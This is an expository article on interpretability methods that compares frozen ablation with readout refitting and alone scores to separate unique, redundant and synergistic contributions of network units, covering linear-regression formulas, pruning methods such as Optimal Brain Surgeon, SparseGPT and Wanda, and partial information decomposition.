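# Measuring unique and redundant contributions of neural network components by ablation and by refitting

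## What does it mean for a component to contribute uniquely or redundantly?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a prediction by passing it through many small parts whose settings come from training. To find out what some of those parts contribute, researchers usually remove them and record how much worse the network performs. They can leave the rest of the network as trained, or they can re-optimise the step that turns the remaining signals into a prediction before scoring the network. The two methods often give different results. Removing a part can make the network perform much worse without re-optimisation but no worse with it, because another part carries a copy of the same signal that the network had not been using.

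A component's contribution is *unique* when no other component supplies the same information about the target, and *redundant* when another component does. Whether a contribution is unique or redundant therefore depends on the other components in the network.

### Components and the signals they carry

The smallest part of a network is the *unit*, or neuron. For each input to the network, a unit computes one number, its *activation*, from the numbers it receives. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each layer takes its input only from the layer before it.

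Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and modifies that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a *residual stream*, which is the running sum, at each token's position, of the original vector and everything the layers have added to it. A transformer layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP, whose units work on each position separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final sum into a score for every token that could come next. Gaperon, the language model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour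 Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

Removing a component is easy to define because everything enters the residual stream by addition. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the stream after an attention step equals the stream before it plus one term per head. To remove a head, a researcher replaces its term with something uninformative. *Weight Patching* (2026) also treats single MLP units as separate additions to the stream. Two heads can be redundant if they add the same signal, since later layers receive only the total, which doesn't show how many heads it came from.

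A *component* is any part that a researcher can remove on its own: an input, a unit, a head, a whole layer, or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of activations. Directions matter most in the residual stream, because its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. Individual MLP units do have special meaning, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which therefore looks for interpretable features among them. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) uses "neuron" more loosely, for anything from a single unit to the subspace of an attention head. A *group* is a set of components that a researcher removes together.

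### Three measurements

A *readout* is the function that turns a layer's activations into a prediction. It is often linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The last layer of a network is a readout. Researchers also train separate readouts, called *probes*, on a network's activations without changing the network, to test whether they can decode some property from them. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes linear probing as a common way to check whether the residual stream encodes a piece of information. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, and the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as correlational.

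*Ablation* replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, the component's average, or its activation on some other input. The choice of value matters because zeros could be far from anything the rest of the network normally receives. For this reason, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, held the internal memory of robot-control networks at its average when testing whether the networks used it. *Refitting* re-optimises the readout on the components that remain after a removal.

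Performance here is the share of the target's variance that a readout predicts, so 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always guessing the mean. The *frozen drop* of a group is the performance lost by ablating the group without changing any weights. It tests whether this particular readout relies on the group.

For the *refitted drop*, the researcher removes the group, refits the readout on the remaining components, and compares its performance with that of a readout fitted on all components. The drop is the performance that the other components could not recover. The *alone score* is the performance of a readout fitted only on the group, which shows whether the group carries any information about the target.

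### A worked example with four units

Suppose the target is y = s1 + s2, where s1 and s2 are independent signals with mean 0 and variance 1, so y has variance 2. A layer has four units. Units a and b both carry s1, unit c carries s2, and unit d carries noise unrelated to either. Training has produced a linear readout with weights (1, 0, 1, 0), so the prediction is a + c = s1 + s2 and the error is zero.

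We first compute the frozen drops by ablating each unit in turn, setting it to its mean, 0. Ablating a leaves s2 as the prediction. The error is then s1, whose variance of 1 is half the variance of the target, so the drop is 50%. Ablating c leaves s1 as the prediction, and the drop is also 50%. Units b and d have a weight of zero, so ablating them changes nothing.

If we refit the readout after removing a, the best weights on b, c and d are (1, 1, 0). This readout predicts y perfectly, so the refitted drop of a is 0%. The refitted drop of b is also 0%, because the readout can predict y without b. If we remove c, no remaining unit carries s2, so the best available prediction is s1 and the loss stays at 50% even after refitting. Removing d does not increase the loss.

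The alone scores use a readout on one unit at a time. A readout on a or on b predicts s1 and captures half the variance. A readout on c predicts s2 and also captures half. A readout on d predicts nothing.

| Removed | Signal | Readout weight | Frozen drop | Refitted drop | Alone score | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | s1 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | used copy |
| b | s1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | unused copy |
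| c | s2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | unique unit |
| d | noise | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | irrelevant unit |
| a and b | s1 | 1 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | unique as a group |

We need all three measurements to tell the four units apart. Without the alone score, the unused copy b would look the same as the noise in d. Without the refitted drop, a, which has a stand-in, would look the same as c, which has none. Without the frozen drop, a would look the same as b, although the network depends on a and not on b.

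In the last row, units a and b each have a refitted drop of zero, but deleting both loses half the target. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a textbook chapter on removal and retraining, shows the same problem in real data. In its example, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) was trained to predict bicycle rentals from weather and calendar data, and temperature was among the most important inputs. After an exact copy of the temperature column was added and the forest was retrained, the refitted drops of both columns were almost zero, though the forest could hardly have been ignoring temperature. The chapter recommends either removing one input at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal, or removing strongly correlated inputs as a group.

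Training could also have ended with the weights (0, 1, 1, 0), or with any pair of weights on a and b that sums to 1. All of these readouts are perfect. With (0, 1, 1, 0), the frozen drops of a and b swap, while their refitted drops and alone scores stay the same. The frozen drop therefore describes one trained readout, while the other two measurements describe the activations and the kind of readout fitted to them. In *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring the importance of inputs, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "model importance", which concerns how a single fixed model uses its inputs, from "learner importance", which concerns the training procedure and usually requires refitting.

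Real signals are rarely exact copies. In a simulation by Burk and colleagues, the target is 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise. Another input, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but plays no part in the target, and x4 is irrelevant. They trained a random forest, then shuffled one input at a time without retraining it. Shuffling x1 raised the squared error by 6.67, x3 by 1.82, x2 by 0.15 and x4 by almost nothing. So the forest relied slightly on x2, about 2% as much as on x1. XGBoost, a different tree-based learner, relied on x2 less than 0.1% as much as on x1.

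When they refitted a forest without each input in turn, x1 and x3 again scored highest, and x2 (0.002) scored lower than even the irrelevant x4 (0.004). Refitting alone therefore makes x2 look like noise, although its alone score is about 50%, calculated from the set-up with all inputs at variance 1. Input x1 keeps a large refitted drop even though x2 partly copies it, because their correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of x1's variance that x2 cannot reproduce.

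Burk and colleagues themselves see little practical use in fitting a model on one input at a time, since ordinary measures of association work better. They are right about a single unit with a linear readout, because the alone score is then just the squared correlation with the target. The score is worth computing for groups of units, where a single correlation can't replace it.

### Many copies, small drops

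In the four-unit example, the readout put all its weight on one copy, but a trained network may well spread the weight across copies. If a and b each have a weight of ½, ablating either one leaves an error of ½·s1, with variance ¼, and the frozen drop falls from 50% to 12.5%. With ten copies weighted 0.1 each, ablating any one gives a frozen drop of 0.5%. These ten drops add up to 5%, but ablating all ten copies together still gives a drop of 50%.

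This pattern can make single-unit ablations look like null results. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports on a language model in which some units respond in interpretable ways to grammatical features, such as whether a word is a function word or a content word. Ablating one such unit changed the next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (the natural-logarithm unit of information). The paper attributes this to redundancy, with each feature carried by many units, but an irrelevant unit would also have a negligible frozen drop. The better evidence for redundancy is that ablating a whole block of units had a larger effect than the separate ablations would suggest, which would not be expected if the units were irrelevant.

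Refitting after a removal can noticeably reduce the number of parameters a trained network needs. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) pruned small networks by permanently deleting weights or units, without changing the remaining weights. To preserve performance, they had to keep more parameters than the number of directions in weight space that were enough to recover it. Refitting only the output layer closed much of that gap.

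In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with 4,096 hidden units and ranked the units by the size of their weights. In one version, about 431 units accounted for 99.9% of the total. Keeping only these units and refitting the readout largely restored the full network's test performance, so the refitted drop for the other nine-tenths was small. Those remaining units could be unused copies or noise. Measuring their alone score would help distinguish the two.

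Some targets depend on a combination of signals, so that neither group predicts anything without the other. The refitted drop counts this *synergistic* information along with unique information. The four-unit example has no synergistic information.

### Older drop-one methods

Long before neural networks existed, neurologists inferred what a region of the brain does from what patients lost after damage to it. Because a brain partly reorganises in the months after an injury, lesion studies don't cleanly separate the immediate drop in performance, which ablation measures, from the drop that remains after adaptation, which refitting measures.

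Statisticians faced the same problem in regression, where it is hard to divide credit among correlated predictors. *Relative Importance of Regressors in Linear Models* (Groemping, 2023) documents a package that offers metrics called "first" and "last", and cites a 1968 article by Darlington on multiple regression in psychology. The names refer to when a predictor enters the regression, so "first" corresponds to its alone score and "last" to its refitted drop. Predictors can also enter as groups, according to the help page for *calc.relimp*, the function that computes these metrics.

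One way to check a neural network for redundancy is to remove units in pairs and larger groups. Dai and colleagues trace this method to work by Sietsma and Dow in 1988, and warn that the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs.

Both drops later got standard names in machine learning. Breiman introduced *permutation importance* for random forests in 2001. This method shuffles one input across the examples, leaves the model unchanged, and records the extra error, which is a frozen drop. In 2018 Lei and colleagues described *leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO), which fits the model again without the input and so gives a refitted drop. The version for several inputs at once is called leave-one-group-out.

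## What do the two drops measure when the readout is linear?

For a linear readout fitted by least squares, both drops have exact formulas in terms of the readout's weights and the covariances among the units, so a researcher can compute them without removing any units. The frozen drop is the variance of what the group adds to the prediction. The refitted drop is the part of that variance that the remaining units cannot predict.

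### The frozen drop

Let x be the list of a layer's activations and w the list of readout weights, so that the prediction is the weighted sum w′x. Subtracting the mean from each activation and from the target y removes the need for a constant term in the readout. The covariance matrix S has each unit's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere.

A removal splits the units into the removed group G and the remaining units R. The weights split accordingly into w_G and w_R, and the matrix S splits into blocks. S_GG holds the covariances within G, S_RR holds those within R, and S_GR (or its transpose, S_RG) holds those between G and R.

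Least squares picks the weights with the smallest mean squared error. At that minimum, the error e = y − w′x is uncorrelated with every unit. If it were correlated with one, a small change in that unit's weight would reduce the mean squared error.

Write g = w_G′x_G for the group's contribution to the prediction. Ablation replaces every unit in the group with its mean, which is now zero, so the prediction loses g and the error becomes e + g. Since e is uncorrelated with every unit in the group, it is also uncorrelated with g, and the variance of e + g is the variance of e plus the variance of g. The mean squared error has therefore risen by the variance of g:

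frozen drop = w_G′ S_GG w_G

For a single unit, this is the squared weight times the unit's variance. Dividing by the variance of y gives a percentage, as in the four-unit example.

The formula doesn't include the covariances between the group and the remaining units. They influenced the weights during training, but they don't affect the frozen drop once the weights are fixed. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, proved the matching result for shuffling an input, which on average causes a drop exactly twice as large as mean replacement does, whatever the correlations. In their simulation with ten inputs, the importance ranking from linear models was the same whether the first two inputs were independent or strongly correlated.

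The frozen drop does depend on covariances inside the group. For two units, it is the sum of their separate drops plus twice the product of their weights and their covariance. If both weights and the covariance are positive, removing both units produces a larger drop than the two single removals combined.

### The refitted drop

After the removal, a new readout must predict y = w_R′x_R + g + e from the remaining units. These units already supply the first term, and they cannot help predict e because it is uncorrelated with all of them. Refitting can therefore improve only the prediction of g, the removed contribution.

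The best linear prediction of g from the remaining units has the weights S_RR⁻¹ S_RG w_G, by the usual regression formula. Refitting adds these to the old weights w_R. The part of g that this prediction misses stays in the error, and its variance is the refitted drop:

refitted drop = w_G′ (S_GG − S_GR S_RR⁻¹ S_RG) w_G

The matrix in brackets is the covariance of the group's units after subtracting from each one its best linear prediction from the remaining units. Taking one formula from the other leaves the gap between the two drops:

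gap = w_G′ S_GR S_RR⁻¹ S_RG w_G

The gap between the two drops is the variance of the part of g, the group's contribution, that the remaining units can predict. If they can predict 80% of the variance of g, the refitted drop is 20% of the frozen drop. If the group is uncorrelated with the remaining units, the two drops are equal. For a single unit, the frozen drop divided by the refitted drop is the variance inflation factor, which statisticians use to flag predictors that overlap heavily with others.

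Only g matters here, and g is a single weighted sum. A group may carry many signals that no other unit carries and still have a refitted drop of zero, if those signals don't help predict this target and the readout gives them no weight. The other units may also be able to reproduce g without being able to reproduce each unit in the group.

### Why refitting cannot increase the drop, and when it does

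The gap is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and the refitted drop cannot exceed the frozen drop. The same result follows without the algebra. Once ablation has fixed the group at a constant, the old readout is a function of the remaining units that refitting could also choose, so the best refitted readout cannot do worse. This argument also holds for nonlinear readouts, as long as the refit reaches its minimum and both drops use the same examples and the same loss.

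The choice of loss matters because a readout that is better by one measure may be worse by another. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1989 paper on shrinking networks, Le Cun, Denker and Solla removed the second-to-last layer of a network that classified handwritten digits. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. The layer's contribution was therefore positive when measured by squared error and negative when measured by test accuracy.

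Weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, weakens the guarantee in a similar way. The refit then minimises the error plus the penalty, so only that sum is guaranteed to be no higher than the old readout's. The frozen formula also changes, because a penalised readout's errors stay slightly correlated with the units. If the penalty is λ times the sum of squared weights, the formula gains a term equal to 2λ times the sum of the group's squared weights.

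The inequality can fail on held-out data. Suppose a layer has 101 independent, normally distributed units with variance 1, and the target is exactly x1 + x2. A readout fitted on 201 examples finds the correct weights. After x1 is ablated, the readout predicts x2, so the frozen drop is 1, or 50% of the target's variance, on new examples as well.

Refitting on the other 100 units leaves x1 as noise that none of them can predict. With 100 weights and 201 examples, least squares still fits about half of this noise by chance, so the refitted drop is only about 25% on the fitting data. On new examples, these chance fits add error. For normally distributed inputs, the added error averages the noise variance times 100/(201 − 100 − 1), or 1. The total error is then 2, the same as guessing the mean, so the refitted drop is 100%.

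So the same removal has a refitted drop of 25% or 100%, depending on which examples the researcher scores it on. The correct value, with unlimited data, is 50%. With 10,101 examples, the held-out drop would average 50.5%. A refitted drop well above the frozen drop is a sign that the refit had too little data, and is little evidence about the group itself.

The frozen drop is also wrong on held-out data, because its derivation assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with the units, and least squares guarantees this only on the fitting data. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) considers a linear model with an input whose true weight is zero. The input's fitted weight usually differs slightly from zero, and the fitted weights of the inputs correlated with it also differ slightly from their true values. When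 the input is shuffled, the product of these two errors leaves an apparent importance that does not shrink to zero with more test examples, because the weights come from a fixed training set.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines the importance of an input separately for the best possible predictors in the whole population, for the models that a researcher actually fits, and for the estimate from a limited evaluation sample. Removing an input can never reduce the error in the first case, but this isn't guaranteed in the other two. A held-out refitted drop can therefore be slightly negative for an input that only helped the full model overfit.

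They also note that, as a practical compromise in their own simulations, they chose any tunable model settings once, using all inputs, and reused them for every refit. Settings that suit the full model may not suit a smaller one, and when they don't, the refitted model performs worse than it could and the measured drop is too large.

### Two correlated units

A two-unit example illustrates the formulas. Let y = x1 + x2, where both units have variance 1 and their correlation is r. The readout weights are (1, 1), the error is zero, and the variance of y is 2 + 2r.

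The drop from ablating x1 is its squared weight times its variance, which is 1 for every r. Refitting without x1 raises the weight on x2 from 1 to 1 + r, because the best linear prediction of x1 from x2 is r·x2. The drop after refitting is 1 − r², the variance of the part of x1 that x2 cannot predict. The table lists both drops as shares of the target's variance.

| Correlation r | Variance of y | Frozen drop of x1 | Refitted drop of x1 | Weight on x2 after refitting |
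|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 26% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 33% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 75% | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 500% | 95% | 0.1 |

At r = 0.9 the two units carry mostly the same information, and refitting recovers four-fifths of the drop caused by ablation. The separate frozen drops add up to only 53%, although removing both units lowers performance by 100%. The remaining 47% is the covariance term between the two units.

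The frozen drop of 500% at r = −0.9 is correct. The two units mostly cancel, and the target is the small remainder, with a variance of only 0.2. With x1 ablated, the prediction is x2, which has five times the variance of the target and has the wrong sign about as often as the right one. The error has variance 1, so performance falls from 100% to −400%, far worse than guessing the mean.

Refitting corrects the scale of the prediction by cutting the weight on x2 to 0.1, but it can't recover much more because x2 alone predicts only 5% of this target. The refitted drop is therefore 95%. It can't exceed 100%, because a refitted readout can always predict the mean. The frozen drop can exceed 100%. When it does, at least part of the drop comes from remaining weights that are no longer right for the inputs that are left, so the drop doesn't measure how much information the group carried.

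The refitted drop is 19% of the frozen drop in both extreme rows because 1 − r² doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation. The ratio of the two drops measures how well the remaining units can replace the removed unit's contribution. It doesn't measure how much of the target they can still predict, which differs greatly between the two rows.

### Identical copies

Suppose m units all carry the same signal s, with variance 1, and the target is s. As with units a and b in the four-unit example, any weights that sum to 1 give a perfect readout. Ablating some of the units removes their share of the weight, so the frozen drop is the square of that share.

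If the readout spreads its weight evenly, ablating k of the m copies causes a drop of (k/m)² of the variance. With ten copies, the drop is 1% for removing one, 25% for removing five, and 81% for removing nine. If the readout puts all its weight on one copy, ablating that copy causes a drop of 100%, and ablating the other nine causes no drop. With two copies, the weights (2, −1) also give a perfect readout, but ablating the first copy leaves −s as the prediction, which is a drop of 400%.

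Refitting gives a drop of zero in all of these cases, provided one copy remains. (When several do, S_RR has no inverse, because many sets of weights give the same prediction. Any of them will do, and software normally uses the pseudoinverse to pick one.)

The frozen drop of a copy therefore depends on which of these perfect readouts training produces. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, makes an even split much more likely. Among weights that sum to 1, the sum of squares is 1/m for an even split and 1 when a single copy has all the weight. Gradient descent without a penalty also produces the even split if all readout weights start at zero, because identical units receive identical updates. A penalty on absolute weights favours neither readout, since the absolute values sum to 1 in both cases.

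Weight decay splits the prediction evenly between copies only when they are the same size. If one unit carries s and another carries 2s, the smallest weights that give a perfect readout are 0.2 and 0.4. The first unit then supplies a fifth of the prediction and the second four-fifths, so their frozen drops are 4% and 64%. Ranking the units by frozen drop would put the second far ahead, although each could replace the other completely.

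In practice, copies are rarely exact. Suppose two units each carry s plus independent noise with variance 0.1. Least squares now has a unique solution, which gives each unit a weight of about 0.48, and the frozen drop of either unit is 25%. The refitted drop rises from zero to about 4%, because the readout can no longer average two noisy copies to cancel some of the noise. A small refitted drop may therefore mean only that a unit improves the measurement of a signal that is available elsewhere.

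### The same distinction in pruning

Pruning a network requires a score for each weight that predicts how much deleting it will hurt performance. The two classic scores correspond to the two drops.

Le Cun and colleagues introduced the first, Optimal Brain Damage. They approximated the training error around the trained weights by a quadratic function. Its curvature comes from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. Because H was too large to compute in full, they kept only its diagonal. The score of weight k is then

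H_kk · w_k² / 2

This score is the predicted increase in error when weight k is set to zero and the other weights stay fixed. For a linear readout on centred activations, with the error defined as half the mean squared error, H is the covariance matrix S. The frozen drop of unit k is S_kk · w_k², and the score is half of that only because the error is defined with a factor of one half.

Keeping only the diagonal also meant that the predicted increase in error from deleting many weights was the sum of their separate scores, which is badly wrong for copies. Le Cun and colleagues compared this sum with the actual increase in error in a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters. The two matched for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters, after which the actual error rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to the neglected off-diagonal terms and to effects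 that a quadratic approximation misses.

They also retrained the network after deletion and compared its error with and without retraining. With retraining, performance stayed almost the same on both training and test data until they had deleted about 1,500 parameters (60%). So they used a frozen drop to choose which weights to delete, although the drop that mattered in the end was the one that remained after retraining.

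Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, removed this mismatch in 1992 with a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They looked for the change to all the other weights that keeps the error lowest, on the condition that weight q becomes zero. The score of weight q is the increase in error that remains after this best adjustment:

w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

The denominator uses a diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, which depends on every correlation in H. By a standard identity for matrix inverses, 1/[S⁻¹]_qq equals S_qq − S_qR S_RR⁻¹ S_Rq, the variance of unit q that the other units cannot predict. For a linear readout, the score is therefore half the refitted drop. In the pair above, 1/[S⁻¹]_11 is 1 − r², and the adjustment adds r to the weight on x2, as refitting did.

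With a third unit, the two drops can favor deleting different units. Let y = x1 + x2 + 0.5·x3, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, x3 is independent of both, and all three have variance 1. The frozen drops, measured as increases in squared error, are 1, 1 and 0.25, so Optimal Brain Damage would delete x3. The refitted drops are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.25, so Optimal Brain Surgeon would delete x1 or x2. After refitting, deleting x1 or x2 increases the error less than deleting x3, because refitting the weights on x1 and x2 can't recover x3's contribution.

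Hassibi and Stork saw the same thing in a small nonlinear network. They trained it on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and deleted one of its nine weights. In the case they illustrate, deleting the smallest weight and deleting the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score each left a network that could not solve the task even after retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the others, and the error went to zero. It deleted a suitable weight from every starting point they tried, while the other methods did so only sometimes.

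They found strong off-diagonal terms in the Hessian of every problem they examined, so the difference extends beyond XOR. On the three MONK's problems, a standard set of benchmarks, their method matched the accuracy of networks trained with weight decay while keeping 14 of 58, 15 of 39 and 4 of 39 weights. Outside the linear case, though, both scores are approximations that hold near a minimum of the error. Optimal Brain Surgeon also refits more than the readout, since it adjusts every weight in the network.

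Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) reported in *Optimal Brain Surgeon* that the retraining required by Optimal Brain Damage can make a network generalise worse. They interpreted this as putting noise back into the network. The 101-unit example shows the same problem more clearly, because refitting improves performance on the fitting data and worsens it on all other data.

### Pruning language models

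Retraining a large language model after every deletion would take far too much compute, so current methods often prune it in one shot, using a small sample of text and no further training. They work through the model one linear layer at a time. Each output of a layer is a linear readout of the layer's inputs, and the target is the value of that output before pruning. The original error on the sample text is therefore zero, and the formulas for the two drops hold exactly.

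*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) used the Optimal Brain Surgeon score and adjustment for this purpose. In its largest test, it deleted up to 60% of the weights in each layer of a model with 175 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy. Deleting the smallest weights without any adjustment preserved accuracy only up to 10% and ruined the model beyond 30%. The adjustment moves the signal that a deleted connection carried onto surviving inputs correlated with it, as *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes for another kind of network.

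Full refitting would still be too slow, because each output loses a different set of weights and would need its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT works through the inputs from left to right and adjusts only the weights it has not reached yet. All outputs can then share the same inverses, but fewer weights are left to compensate for later deletions. *ROSE* (2026) uses the same method but processes the inputs in a different order.

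The main alternative, Wanda, does not adjust the remaining weights. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of its input. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains that this amounts to deleting the weights with the smallest w² times the mean square of the input, which is a frozen drop with zero as the replacement value. Sun and colleagues showed that SparseGPT's score reduces to theirs when the off-diagonal terms are ignored, and called Wanda "a renaissance of OBD". Both methods are still in common use. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), for example, uses these two to represent one-shot pruning.

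Wanda and SparseGPT perform about equally well at moderate levels of pruning, but SparseGPT does better when fewer weights remain. Sun and colleagues measured an average accuracy over seven tasks of 66.7% for Wanda and 66.3% for SparseGPT after deleting half the weights of LLaMA-65B. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared the methods by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The unpruned Llama 2 7B scored 5.12. It scored 6.31 under Wanda and 6.09 under SparseGPT with half its weights deleted, and 18.81 and 10.64 with 65% deleted.

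Refitting may not explain the whole difference, because SparseGPT also chooses different weights to delete. Kong and colleagues tested another method, Wisp+, which does no refitting but selects weights by a better score. At 65% sparsity, it closed 68% of the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT on the same model. To isolate the contribution of refitting, an experiment would have to delete the same weights with and without it.

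Kong and colleagues also tried Whisper, a version of SparseGPT that is closer to the formulas for centred activations. SparseGPT normally builds its Hessian from raw activations, which treats deleting a weight as replacing its input with zero. Whisper builds the Hessian mostly from differences between pairs of inputs, which gives the covariance matrix up to a constant factor. Kong and colleagues used it only in the two parts of each MLP where it helped, and perplexity at 65% sparsity fell from 10.64 to 9.46. Using the differences alone could make the method unstable, because they carry no information about the average level of a layer's output, so Kong and colleagues mixed in 1% of the ordinary Hessian.

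All these scores concern the output of one layer. A low SparseGPT score means that other inputs to the same layer can replace this one for a particular output, whether or not the rest of the model uses that output. The scores usually can't be compared between layers, as *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) points out, so the researcher has to decide separately how much to delete from each.

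## Does the refitted drop isolate unique information?

The refitted drop isolates a group's unique information only when there is no synergy between the group and the remaining components. Otherwise, the drop also includes the synergistic information, and neither more data nor a better readout removes it. A unit can have a large refitted drop while carrying no information about the target on its own.

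For example, let the target y and some noise n be independent, both with variance 1. Unit p carries y + n and unit q carries n. The readout p − q predicts the target perfectly. Without q, the best readout uses only p and predicts half the variance, so the refitted drop of q is 50%, even though q contains only noise and its alone score is zero. The noise unit d in the four-unit example had a refitted drop of zero because no other unit contained the same noise.

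### Four kinds of information

In information theory, the *entropy* H(Y) of a target Y is the uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The *mutual information* I(Y;X) is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y.

Mutual information also measures how well a readout can perform. Suppose a readout assigns a probability to each possible outcome of Y, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With no inputs, the lowest possible loss is H(Y). With X as input, the lowest possible loss is H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, which is I(Y;X) bits lower.

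Let X1 be the group and X2 the remaining components. With an ideal readout, the group's alone score is I(Y;X1). The refitted drop is H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2), which is the *conditional mutual information* I(Y;X1|X2).

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the total into redundant information R, unique information U1 and U2, and synergistic information S, none of which can be negative. This is *partial information decomposition* (PID):

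I(Y;X1,X2) = R + U1 + U2 + S

I(Y;X1) = R + U1

I(Y;X2) = R + U2

Subtracting the last line from the first gives the refitted drop:

I(Y;X1|X2) = U1 + S

The alone score thus mixes unique with redundant information, and the refitted drop mixes unique with synergistic information.

Two simple cases separate the terms completely. In the first, X1 and X2 are copies of one fair bit, which is also the target. Each copy has an alone score of 1 bit and a refitted drop of 0, so U1 and S are both zero and the whole bit is redundant.

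In the second case, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Either input alone gives no information about the target, so both alone scores are 0. Together they determine it, so removing either one loses 1 bit of information about the target, even after refitting. An alone score of zero means that R and U1 are both zero, so the refitted drop of 1 bit is entirely synergistic and neither input has any unique information.

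### Shared variance and suppression

Researchers who score readouts by variance often estimate what two groups share by adding the two alone scores and subtracting the joint score. In the correlated pair from the previous section, with y = x1 + x2 and correlation r, each unit's alone score is its squared correlation with y, (1 + r)/2. The alone scores sum to 1 + r and the joint score is 100%, so the shared variance is (1 + r) − 1 = r.

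| Correlation r | Alone score of each unit | Joint score | Shared variance | Refitted drop of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 100% | +90% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| −0.9 | 5% | 100% | −90% | 95% |

Two units cannot literally share −90% of a variance. The difference d = x1 − x2 is uncorrelated with the target y. Unit x1 is half of y plus half of d, and x2 is half of y minus half of d. At r = −0.9, y has variance 0.2 and d has variance 3.8, so 95% of each unit's variance comes from d. Either unit alone is therefore nearly useless for predicting y, but adding them cancels d exactly. This effect, called *suppression*, produces the negative number and also explains why the noise unit q was useful.

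In PID terms, the sum of the two alone scores minus the joint score is (R + U1) + (R + U2) − (R + U1 + U2 + S) = R − S. This difference, called the *co-information*, is redundancy minus synergy, so it can be zero even when both are large.

An example in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) shows this. The target consists of three independent fair bits. One source contains the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit XORed with a random key. The other source contains the second bit and the key. The sources score 2 bits and 1 bit alone and 3 bits jointly, so the co-information is zero. But the second bit is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both sources.

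The balance also depends on the performance measure. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent, normally distributed units plus noise, all with variance 1. Each unit predicts a third of the variance and the pair predicts two-thirds, so the shared variance is zero. In bits, each unit scores 0.29 alone and the pair scores 0.79, so the co-information is −0.21 bits, a net synergy. Bits measure the proportional reduction in the remaining error, so whichever unit is added second contributes more bits, because it removes the same amount of variance when less error is left.

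### Three equations for four unknowns

The two alone scores and the joint score provide three equations, but PID has four unknowns. The refitted drops add no independent equation, because each is the joint score minus an alone score. The frozen drop doesn't help either, because it describes one trained readout, not the information in its inputs.

The equations do put limits on unique information. Since no term can be negative, U1 cannot exceed the group's alone score or its refitted drop. Redundant information cannot exceed the remaining components' alone score, so U1 is at least the group's alone score minus theirs.

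If we treat shares of variance like bits, these limits imply that at most 5% of the target is unique to either unit in the correlated pair, because the smaller of the two scores is 5% at both r = 0.9 and r = −0.9. At r = −0.9, at least 90 of the 95 percentage points in the refitted drop must then be synergistic.

An exact value requires an extra definition, usually of redundancy or unique information. Williams and Beer defined redundancy with a measure called I_min. For each outcome of the target, they computed how much each source reduces that outcome's surprise on average, took the smaller amount, and averaged these amounts over outcomes.

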